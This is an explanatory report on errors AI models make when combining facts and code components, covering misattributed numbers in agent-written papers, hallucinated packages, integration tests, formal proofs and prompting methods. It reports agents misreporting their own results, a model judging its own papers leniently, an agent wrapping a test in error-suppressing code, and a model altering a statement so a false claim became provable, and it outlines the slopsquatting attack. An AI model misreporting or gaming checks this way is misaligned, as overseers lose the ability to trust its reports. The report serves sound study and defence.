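Merged identities still occur in widely used products. In 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading a false claim online that he had convictions for sexual offences. According to a Globe and Mail article in the AI Incident Database, Google's AI-generated summary had blended his biography with that of another man, who apparently had the same last name. The First Nation apologised. MacIsaac sued Google, but The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that he dropped the case in August.

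A Munich court found that Google's AI summaries had falsely connected two publishers with scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google disputes the ruling.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a database of facts drawn from a language model. Some entries wrongly merge two things. One entry treats GSettings and dconf as the same piece of Linux software, although GSettings is the interface that programs use and dconf is usually where GSettings stores the data. Another appears to merge two noblewomen named Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart.

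Numbers can cause the same confusion as names, because the same value may appear in many places with different meanings. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers in which AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reported experiments they had run. Annotators compared numbers from 18 papers with the files that the agents had saved. Of the 211 numbers that reported a result, 53 had no support from the right source. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

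One paper compared errors of 0.045 and 0.026, but the 0.045 was a standard deviation from a different run. Another paper reported an older method's accuracy as the new method's. A third reported that a technique multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

Searching the files for each number would have missed most of these errors. In two samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. As with Dick Hanley, the checker needs to know whether the number appears somewhere and what it refers to.

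### Which errors are common

Citations that fail to support the whole sentence are common. Hirsch and colleagues found poor citation recall in current deep research systems. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites a separate evaluation, DeepTRACE, in which the citation accuracy of deep research agents ranged from 40% to 80%. These figures don't separate partly supported sentences from unsupported ones, so the share that are partly supported is uncertain.

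Numbers attached to the wrong result also seem common, at least in papers that agents write about their own experiments. When adjusted for how the sample was chosen, the results of Alfaqeeh and colleagues imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the reported numbers lacked support from the right source. When GPT-6 Astra judged whether the papers matched the code, it found mismatches on none of the relevant criteria for its own papers, 28% for those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 56–84% for those by six other agents. Typical mismatches were small. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

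Astra was judging its own work, so its results should be treated with caution. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 30 of the papers and passed 12, compared with Astra's 6. But Claude also found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so bias in Astra's favour probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on omissions. Ten scientists read a model's answers to questions about their own papers. Eight noticed answers that missed the main point, and eight noticed answers that left out details. In an earlier round, one answer listed several limitations of a method but not the main one, exponential growth in the number of combinations. One of the ten scientists was especially worried about omissions because a reader who didn't know the paper could not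 tell that something was missing.

Eight of the ten scientists also complained of disjointed answers, such as ones that discussed each paper in isolation when the question was about all of them together. Three noticed facts credited to the wrong paper, and two found this when using a checklist. These are counts of scientists, so they don't give an error rate. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model from 2023, and newer systems would probably do better.

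Some real reports make unsupported claims about causes, generalise too broadly or play down conflicts between findings, but how often this happens is unknown. Huang and colleagues listed 22 kinds of error from a pilot study of real failures, including treating a correlation as a cause, comparing results from incompatible periods, and quoting contradictory findings as if they agreed. In their main test, 27.0% of the claims lacked support. They chose important claims and ones that an automated checker had doubted, so the share in a whole report is probably lower. They don't break the 27.0% down by kind of error.

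*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also built its categories from runs of research agents. Its category "unsupported commitment" covers final conclusions that lack support, which could include false causes or overgeneralisations. DeepTRACE found that research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers to debated questions, which is some indirect evidence on conflicts between sources.

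Much of the remaining evidence comes from errors that researchers provoked or planted. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes some passages that put two unrelated people from the same profession side by side, to trick models into confusing them. *HAD* used GPT-4o to insert errors of each kind into correct answers. Such tests show that an error is possible, or whether a checker can find it, but not how often models make it in ordinary use.

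The evidence is weakest for errors in the order of events. Martin-Boyle and colleagues saw such errors in their first set of 68 answers, but none of the ten scientists reported one in the second round. The small models that Yu and colleagues tested often put four events in the wrong order, but the questions only required ordering events. The false stories in the MontageLie benchmark were made deliberately by rearranging true statements. It remains unclear how often the strongest current models get the order of events wrong in a long report when nobody is trying to cause the mistake.

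## Errors in programs built from several components, and how to test for them

A program that combines several libraries (packages of reusable code) can fail the way the biography of Dick Hanley did, with every part right but the connection wrong. A call to a library is like a component claim, because a reviewer can check it against the library's documentation. But when the result of one call becomes the input of another, the program also assumes that the value means the same thing in both libraries. This assumption is a linking claim, and the code usually doesn't state it.

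The table gives five invented examples. Each component works as its own documentation describes.

| What conflicts | First component | Second component | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Calls a function that version 1 of a library has | Version 2 of the library, which has no such function | The program stops when it reaches the call |
| Unit | Returns a distance in miles | Reads the number as kilometres | The program runs, and every distance is too short |
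| Data format | Writes 3 April as 03/04/2026 | Reads the month first | The program runs and books 4 March |
| Error handling | Returns a price of 0 when a lookup fails | Adds up the prices | The program runs, and the total is too low |
| Unstated assumption | Returns at most 100 orders per request | Treats the reply as the complete list | The program is right until there are more than 100 orders |

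The missing function is the easiest error to find, because the program stops and prints a message that points to the line. With the other errors, the program usually runs to the end and returns something plausible. The date error is especially awkward because its effect depends on the day tested. With 13 April the program stops, since there is no thirteenth month, while 3 April gives the wrong date and 4 April gives the right one.

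### Invented functions and wrong results

Models sometimes call functions that don't exist. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that these errors do less harm than any other kind of hallucination, because anyone who runs the program gets an error message straight away. The developer can fix the call or give the message back to the model, and an agent that runs its own code will often fix the call without being asked. A false date in a report, by contrast, produces no error message. Willison worries more about mistakes that the computer doesn't catch, in code whose tidy structure and convincing comments make it look right.

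This argument works well for code that runs every time, but less well for code that rarely runs. In languages such as Python and JavaScript, a missing function normally causes an error only when the program reaches the line that calls it. If the invented function is in the part that handles refused payments, the program may work for months until a payment is refused. Willison makes a related point about code that rarely runs, and recommends trusting no code until you have seen it work.

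Automatic repair can also make matters worse. An agent that gets an error from a price lookup may fix the call, or it may catch the error and return a price of 0. Both changes stop the error message, but the second turns a visible failure into a wrong total.

### Packages that attackers can register

The argument is weakest for invented packages. A developer usually adds a library by giving its name to a package manager, which downloads it from a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). If a model invented the name, the installation normally fails and the developer finds out at once.

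But anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the nonexistent package names in their output, and publish malicious packages under those names. The next developer who follows the same suggestion will download the attacker's package, which can run its code during installation. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the name for this attack, "slopsquatting", to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

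A successful installation therefore proves only that somebody has registered the name. The package may not have existed when the model first suggested it, and it may not do what the model described. A careful attacker could include working versions of the functions the model's code calls, so the program runs and passes its tests. Coding agents add to the risk because they may install packages themselves. As *PackMonitor* (2026) points out, the attacker's code can then run wherever the agent is working, and may steal data or reach other systems.

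*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent package names. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) each answered about 40,000 programming questions in April 2026. Churilov extracted the package names from the answers and looked them up in the live registries. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the mentions were names that did not exist when the model gave them. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of the answers contained at least one such name.

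These figures come from a November revision. Earlier versions, starting in May, gave 4.62% to 6.10%, largely because they counted some correct code as invented. In Python, a package can have one name in the registry and another in code. PyYAML, for example, appears in code as "yaml". A checker that doesn't account for this will report real packages as invented. A model can also confuse the two names and write installation instructions with the name used in code. Churilov suggests that different models invent the same package names partly because tutorials confuse registry names with the names used in code.

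All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' products. Registration seems to be rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

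Two of the five models Churilov tested were small and cheap, and none could search a registry before answering. Agents that can do so could perform much better, so the study gives a rate for models answering from memory, not for the best coding tools of late 2026. Checking names against the registry would remove most invented names, but not those an attacker has already registered, because they pass the check.

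### Single functions compared with whole programs

A model that invents a package has failed to recall a single fact. Testing whether models have extra trouble combining facts requires comparing standalone code with code that depends on other code.

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding tasks of three sizes, drawn from 58 open-source projects in five programming languages. Models had to write one missing function, one missing file, or the entire project, and the researchers then built and tested the result. The best methods got 71.7% of functions, 76.7% of files and 31.0% of whole projects fully correct.

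The score is higher for files than for functions, although a file contains many functions. One likely reason is that the file test included two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and the function test did not. The low score for whole projects partly reflects their length. An average project has 2,464 lines, which is as long as 85 of the functions in the test. If each function were independently right 98.6% of the time, only about 30% of projects that size would have no errors.

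The projects' failures are better evidence about combining components. Projects that could be built usually passed most of their tests, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties were build settings, dependencies and agreement between the parts. Most of those errors stop the program. Giving the agents a skeleton of the project, with its files and interfaces laid out, did not consistently help. But for single functions, showing the model related functions from the same file improved the results.

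*In Line with Context* (2026) makes a narrower comparison using an older model, DeepSeek-V3. Functions that neither call nor are called by other functions in their project scored higher than functions with such connections. The paper attributes the difference to the difficulty of understanding the surrounding code, but also notes that isolated functions tend to be simpler. So this test, too, only partly separates the effect of combining components from that of ordinary difficulty.

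*Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DafnyCOMP, a benchmark that uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer gives each function a contract, which states what must be true of its input (a "requires" clause) and what the function guarantees about its output (an "ensures" clause). The verifier tries to prove that the code keeps the contract for every possible input. In DafnyCOMP, models receive programs of two to five functions without their contracts, which the models must write.

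The best model solved only 2% of programs whose functions form a chain, even with eight attempts at each. Models passed more than 58% of the time on earlier benchmarks with single functions. If each function had an independent 58% chance of passing, about 20% of three-function programs would pass, far more than the 2% observed.

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues give the example of a function that adds up the digits of a number. The code was correct, but the model had left out the guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function in the chain required a number that was not negative, so the verifier rejected the program. Xu and colleagues attributed 39.2% of the 900 failures they analysed to contracts that failed to fit together in ways like this.

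Combining functions accounts for only part of the gap between 58% and 2%, though. The researchers chose complicated functions, and their programs needed about 3.5 times as many annotations as those in DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks. The tasks also differ, because DafnyBench leaves the contracts in place and removes other annotations inside the functions. Writing a contract may be harder than filling in those annotations.

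DafnyCOMP's scores also don't show what models can do now, because its first version tested older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), newer models had to prove properties of larger systems written in the language Rust. Proofs with several parts were still harder, but much less so for Claude Opus 4.5 than for the weaker Sonnet 4.5. Opus's success rate fell from 92% to 87% on tasks whose original proofs relied on helper lemmas, which are smaller results proved separately, while Sonnet's fell from 71% to 57%.

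A third set of results suggests that writing the specification is a large part of the difficulty. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites results on 687 short, self-contained Rust problems of the kind used in coding interviews, where a model had to go all the way from the problem to a verified program. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.51% and Claude Opus 4.7, with one attempt per problem, on 1.88%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores too are probably out of date.

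### A reminder that arrives after the meeting

An error can get past good tests of each component. For example, a program on a computer in New York might remind people of meetings 30 minutes before they start. One library supplies the time of the next meeting in UTC, the international reference time, without labelling it as UTC. Another library works out when to send the reminder, and treats any unlabelled time as local time.

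```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta
from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo

# Library 1: returns UTC, without a label
def next_meeting():
    return datetime(2026, 7, 14, 14, 0)

# Library 2: reads an unlabelled time as local time
def reminder_time(start):
    return start.astimezone() - timedelta(minutes=30)
```

The meeting starts at 14:00 UTC, which in July is 10:00 in New York. The second library takes 14:00 to be New York time and schedules the reminder for 13:30, three and a half hours after the meeting has started. (Python's standard library contains the same trap. Its function `utcnow()` returns UTC without a label, and `timestamp()` reads an unlabelled time as local.)

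Each library has a unit test, which checks one component alone:

```python
def test_next_meeting():
    assert next_meeting() == datetime(2026, 7, 14, 14, 0)

def test_reminder_time():
    start = datetime(2026, 7, 14, 14, 0)
    assert reminder_time(start).strftime("%H:%M") == "13:30"
```

Both tests pass, and each correctly checks its own library. The first confirms that one library returns 14:00 for a meeting at 14:00 UTC. The second confirms that the other sets a reminder at 13:30 for a meeting at 14:00 local time. Neither test gives the first library's output to the second, so they don't detect that one library uses UTC and the other uses local time.

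An end-to-end test follows a real meeting through the whole program and compares the result with what the user needs:

```python
def test_end_to_end():
    new_york = ZoneInfo("America/New_York")
    expected = datetime(2026, 7, 14, 9, 30, tzinfo=new_york)
    assert reminder_time(next_meeting()) == expected
```

On a computer set to New York time, this test fails, because the program returns 13:30 and the user needs 9:30. On a computer set to UTC, as many servers are, it passes, because local time and UTC are the same and the second library's misreading has no effect. In London, the program would be correct all winter, but from the end of March its reminders would come an hour too early. The test has to run under the conditions in which people will use the program.

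The natural fix is to make the first library label its times as UTC, so that the second converts them correctly. But `test_next_meeting` will then fail, because Python doesn't treat a labelled time as equal to an unlabelled one. Someone who trusts the unit tests more than the end-to-end test may undo the fix, thinking it broke the program.

### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Suppose the developer asks the model that wrote the program to write the end-to-end test too. If the model assumed that `next_meeting` returns local time, it will probably write a test with 13:30 as the expected reminder time for a 14:00 meeting, and the test will pass.

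Such a test adds little evidence. Suppose a model misunderstands one connection in ten, and a test catches the mistake unless it rests on the same misunderstanding. If that happens for 10% of the mistakes, 1% of all connections are wrong but pass their tests, and if it happens for 90%, the figure rises to 9%. More tests from the same source hardly change this, just as another agent reading the same summary could not find the invented 18% in the bus fleet report.

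Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, point out that a developer who doesn't think of testing an unusual case probably didn't think of it when writing the code either. Their agent tested code that other people had written, so it was less likely to overlook the same cases. It still wrote at least one test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. Once the agent noticed and removed that code, the test exposed a real bug.

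The expected answer should therefore come from outside the program. For the reminder, it could come from a real calendar entry and a clock, and for an invoice, from one that an accountant has already checked. Settling the expected answers before the model writes any code also helps, since someone who has just seen the program return 13:30 may accept it as reasonable.

### An order for reviewing the code

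The reviewer should check the dependencies first, before anyone installs them, because a malicious package can do its damage during installation. For each one, the reviewer should find the library's official documentation without using the model's link, then compare the package name there with the model's version, letter by letter. Of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one character away from the name of a real package. A package that appeared last month, with no public source code and an unknown publisher, needs an explanation even if its name looks right. The reviewer should also record the exact version, because the model may have learned from an older version of the library.

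Next, the reviewer can read the places where a value passes from one component to another. These are often only a small part of the code, so a reviewer who reads every line with equal attention may spend too little time on them. For each value, the reviewer can write down its unit, time zone and format, what an empty value means, and what happens after an error, then check each answer in the documentation of both components. For the reminder program, two lines of notes, "UTC, no label" and "unlabelled means local", show the conflict before anything runs.

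The next step is to run the program with realistic input and compare the result with an answer worked out by other means. The program should preferably run on a separate machine or in a container (an isolated environment) without access to passwords or customer data. Making something fail on purpose, for example by disconnecting the network or supplying a file with a missing column, is often the quickest way to reach the error-handling code, where an invented function or a price of 0 can go unnoticed.

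The next step is to test properties that should hold across the boundaries for any input. In a property-based test, the programmer states a general rule rather than a single example, and a tool such as the Python library Hypothesis generates many inputs to try to break it. For the reminder program, the rule is that the reminder comes exactly 30 minutes before the meeting, in every time zone and on every date. Almost any time zone other than UTC would expose the error.

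When one component reverses another, a useful test is to run data through both and check that it comes back unchanged. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that found a bug this way in a tool for Amazon's cloud service. A function that was supposed to split a collection of data into pieces returned the first piece over and over, so when the agent put the pieces back together, they didn't match the original.

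The agent ran on more than 100 popular Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of these and found that 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth reporting. Among the reports that a model had scored highest, 86% described real bugs and 81% were worth reporting. The method raises many false alarms, partly because the agent has to guess what the rule should be.

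One false alarm came from the same kind of confusion as the late reminder. The package python-dateutil has a function that gives the date of Easter. The agent tested whether that date was always a Sunday, and for some years it wasn't. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the result was a date in the older Julian calendar. The agent's rule was reasonable and so was the function, but only the maintainers could settle which calendar was right.

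The last step is to check what the tests leave out. A coverage tool is a good place to start because it lists the lines of code that no test has run, but it won't reveal the reminder error, since the two unit tests run every line of both functions. It also helps to look for tests that replace a component with a mock, a stand-in that returns a fixed value. A mock returns whatever its author believed the real component returns, so the test can't show that the belief is true. Every important connection needs at least one test with the real components on both sides.

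### How much a formal proof settles

Tests try a limited number of inputs, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. If a person or a model writes a proof in a suitable language, a small, trusted program can check each step, so the author doesn't need to be reliable. This is the best counterexample to the idea that errors must build up as a model combines more parts, because a proof with thousands of steps is as sound as one with ten if the checker accepts both.

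Until recently, such proofs took experts years. The best-known example is the operating-system core seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, developers working on the Monad blockchain likewise report that verification exposed errors that a review by Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

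According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 small test programs built on those libraries exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. That rules out an important class of security holes, but it doesn't show that the libraries return the right answers. The reminder program, for example, never crashes, so it could pass such a check and still send every reminder late.

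A program may also pass verification without any proof that its result is correct. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a set of short coding problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" clause, so the verifier had not checked whether their results were right. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

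The 1.9% is a harsh measure because a clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. The model was also imitating an example that had no such clause. Vempaty and colleagues blame how researchers report verification, not the method, for making 99.1% look like the share of programs that are correct.

The paper's own system requires every contract to refer to the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Assuming the tests and tools were sound, the specifications in those cases didn't match the task. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires that the answer not be negative. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy it.

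A model can also change a statement so that a false claim becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately false algebra statement into Lean, a language for checked proofs. The original statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows logically from an impossible condition, so the false claim had a valid proof. They also cite an agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

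A proof can also miss errors when it is about a description of the program rather than the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give the example of Etcd, a database that runs across several computers. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd keeps those computers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version from the paper that introduced the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. As with the car wash question, Claude reproduced a familiar pattern instead of using what it had been given. Running the description and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results can help catch this with little effort.

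Even when the specification is right, a proof covers only the code that was verified. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The testing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that the verified program runs on. According to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code itself. These results are strong evidence for the proofs, but they also show that the code outside them still needs testing.

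A proof could rule out the late reminder if it included both libraries and stated that the reminder comes 30 minutes before the meeting, with both times on the same clock. Wayne, a teacher of formal methods, makes the general point in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Someone still has to notice that the two libraries might treat the time differently, and that person can also write the end-to-end test.

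## Setting the task so that the answer can be checked

The late reminder is easy to catch once someone writes down which clock each library uses. Before a model drafts a report, someone can make similar notes on where each fact comes from, what it measures and which conclusions depend on it. A reviewer can then check the notes instead of working out from the finished paragraphs what the model combined.

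Suppose a council officer wants to know whether burglary is worse in Northtown or Southport. Preparing the task takes six steps, and the times given are rough estimates for a comparison based on three short documents.

| Step | What it prevents | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow the question to a place, period and measure | An accurate answer to a different question | 5 minutes |
| 2. Supply the sources, each with a label | Claims from the model's memory that nobody can trace | 5 to 30 minutes, mostly spent finding them |
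| 3. Extract passages from one document at a time | Crediting a fact to the wrong document | One request per document, and a minute to find each quotation in its source |
| 4. Record the entity, date, unit and population for each fact | Merged identities and mismatched figures | 1 or 2 minutes per fact |
| 5. Write each linking claim with its premises | False comparisons, unsupported causes and wrong order | A few minutes per claim |
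| 6. Draft the prose from these records | New claims that slip in during the writing | One more request |

"Worse" could mean more burglaries, a higher rate or a faster increase. The officer might settle on "Which city had more burglaries per resident in 2024?" According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user about such a choice when the answer could change the result. But the guide also gives developers instructions that make the model assume an answer and continue, so the user may not be asked.

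A model can do much of steps 3 to 5. For the burglary question, the result might look like this:

| Row | Entity | Date | Value | Unit | Population | Passage or premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northtown | 2024 | 36 | Burglaries per 10,000 homes | Occupied homes | Northtown police report, page 12: "36 burglaries per 10,000 occupied homes" |
| B | Northtown | 2024 | 2.4 | People per home | Occupied homes | Northtown housing survey, page 3: "an average of 2.4 residents" |
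| C | Southport | 2024 | 30 | Burglaries per 10,000 residents | All residents | Southport police report, page 8: "30 burglaries for every 10,000 residents" |
| Linking claim | Southport compared with Northtown | 2024 | 2 | Ratio of the two rates | All residents | A, B and C: 36 ÷ 2.4 = 15, and 30 ÷ 15 = 2. Assumes that both police forces count the same offences. |

The unit column shows that the two rates need converting first, which is why row B is there. The last row contains an assumption that no source confirms. If Southport counts burglaries of shops and Northtown doesn't, the comparison may be wrong.

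The model can now write that Southport had about twice as many burglaries per resident as Northtown in 2024, if both police forces count the same offences. A reviewer can check that sentence by opening three pages and repeating two divisions.

Writing out the premises can also show that one is missing. For the museum whose visitor numbers fell after a price rise, the table would have a row for each event but none showing that the price rise caused the fall, so the draft should not say "because".

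### Why the right documents are not enough

A model that is given documents doesn't have to recall the facts, which helps a good deal with chains of facts. But it still has to match each claim to the documents that support it. With five documents, a claim could rest on any of 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, so four claims could be cited in 31⁴, or about 920,000, ways.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) make this calculation in *CAGE*, though they accept that a large number of combinations does not by itself cause errors. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make these decisions before the writing starts. This model lists the points that the documents can support and maps each point to its documents. A second model writes the answer from this map, or declines to answer if the map is empty.

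They tested the method on ASQA, a benchmark of questions that need long answers. When GPT-5.5 wrote directly from five retrieved documents, an automated checker found no support in those documents for 38.0% of the facts, and 62.7% of the answers contained at least one unsupported fact. With the map, these figures fell to 7.2% and 15.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of unsupported facts fell from 40.9% to 5.8%. Some of the unsupported facts may have been true facts the models remembered, and part of the improvement may come from declining questions that the documents couldn't answer.

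In another test, Yan and colleagues separated the effect of the map from that of choosing good documents by giving a small writing model the documents selected using the map, but not the map itself. The model's overall score on ASQA, which combines correctness, citation quality and decisions about when to answer, fell from 69.9% to 52.6%. Having the right documents was not enough, at least for a model of that size. The biography of Dick Hanley had the same problem, since its writer had the correct page for each man.

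The map also lowered GPT-5.5's correctness score, from 66.2% to 61.4% on ASQA and from 46.7% to 32.9% on ExpertQA, a benchmark of experts' questions. The mapping model lost supporting evidence in 15.4% of cases, and the writer had no way to recover it. Someone who uses an evidence table should therefore keep the original documents and check them when the table seems to be missing evidence.

These results are only indirect evidence for the full table, because the map links points to documents but has no separate fields for dates, units or populations.

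### Two small changes to a research system

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simpler measures on AI-Q, the research system whose orchestrator writes from other agents' notes. In one version, they replaced the researcher's notes, which combine several documents, with excerpts from the cited pages. In the other, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

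They ran each version on 50 queries. The table gives averages with their standard errors, which measure how much an average typically varies between samples of queries. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
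| Source excerpts in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points, and report quality barely moved. But the standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points each. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the first two rows would be about 5.7 points, so chance could easily explain the gain. All three versions answered the same queries, so a query-by-query comparison might give a clearer result, but the averages alone don't allow one. The evidence is somewhat better for precision, which the excerpts raised by 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6.

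Both measures are still worth trying because they take little effort. Hirsch and colleagues tested them separately, so the effect of using both is unknown. Neither fixes the problem completely, since about three in ten claims that needed a citation still lacked full support. After the added instruction, the researcher's share of the errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, which makes sense because an instruction to the orchestrator can't correct a note that is wrong but has a citation.

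### Asking for quotations first

For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of Claude, recommends having the model first copy out the relevant passages word for word, then base its analysis only on them. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) includes a prompt for the copying step that asks for a separate list of exact passages from each document, and an empty list for any document with nothing relevant. The empty list gives the model something acceptable to return when a document doesn't help.

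Copied text is more reliable. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used human labels on an existing set of model answers and found that the sources failed to support 12.2% of the sentences in the models' own words, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. But a copied sentence has support almost by definition, and a model usually has to write a linking claim in its own words because no source contains the comparison. Quotations therefore guard against errors in rows A, B and C of the burglary table much better than in the last row.

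Pham and colleagues also found problems when support was the only goal. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to maximise the share of its sentences that the sources supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the score for correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When they added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. They avoided these problems by giving credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added something to the question. These experiments changed the model's training, so a prompt may have milder effects. Still, someone comparing prompts should check how much of the question each answer covers, as well as how much of the answer the sources support.

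A model usually generates the words it puts in quotation marks itself, so they may differ from the source (*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). A text search for the exact words will reveal any differences. An exact match establishes only where a passage came from, not whether it supports the claim (*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, 2026). For example, the passage in row C would pass the search even if the model had entered "Northtown" beside it.

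Models are also better at naming the right document than at picking out the right passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compared ways of finding the passage behind each claim, using a score from 0 to 100. On ASQA, matching passages to the answer after the model had written it raised the score from 12.80 to 61.87. This may be a good way to give readers precise references, but it cannot influence what the model wrote.

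### Keeping extraction and writing apart

If the model extracts evidence and drafts text in one request, it can add a fact while writing and attach whichever citation is nearest. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research system that limits this. The model that writes each section receives only the evidence assigned to that section and the end of the text so far. A program then deletes any citation to evidence outside the assigned set but keeps the sentence. An unsupported claim can therefore remain, but the missing citation gives a reviewer a reason to check it.

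In its guidance on citations, OpenAI recommends that developers give each source a fixed label and usually let the model cite blocks of text about a paragraph long. A citation to a whole document is too vague to check quickly, and exact line numbers are harder for models to cite. When sources conflict, the model should cite both sides and describe the disagreement. An evidence table would therefore have separate rows for the police's and the organisers' counts of the marchers.

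OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that long step-by-step instructions, which earlier models needed, can make a newer model's answers mechanical. It recommends describing the result and leaving the method to the model. This advice fits the six steps fairly well if each request is short. The user can ask for a table with certain columns, and later for prose based on that table, without dictating how the model should read the documents.

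### Permission to say "I don't know"

Anthropic also recommends explicitly allowing the model to admit that it doesn't know, and says that this can drastically reduce false information. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *I-CALM*, using short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. With no special instruction, GPT-5 mini answered nearly all of them, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the researchers told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the error rate fell to 22%, but the model answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

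The same instruction affected other models differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, and its error rate fell from 44.4% to 32.5%. A small Llama model answered almost none of them.

Zong and colleagues got a better balance by stating the score for each outcome: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked for a confidence rating and added a few principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers, with an error rate of 35.5%.

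Like the penalties proposed for tests, these points mean that a model gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 70%. A model that judged its chances accurately would be right on more than 70% of the questions it chose to answer, but GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5%. In a related test, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 barely changed its behaviour. The points make a model more cautious, but it doesn't apply the 70% threshold exactly.

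These were all single-fact questions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to linking claims by asking models whether a conclusion followed from a set of statements. Every conclusion was definitely true or false, but adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered the accuracy of three of the cheaper commercial models by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had much the same effect.

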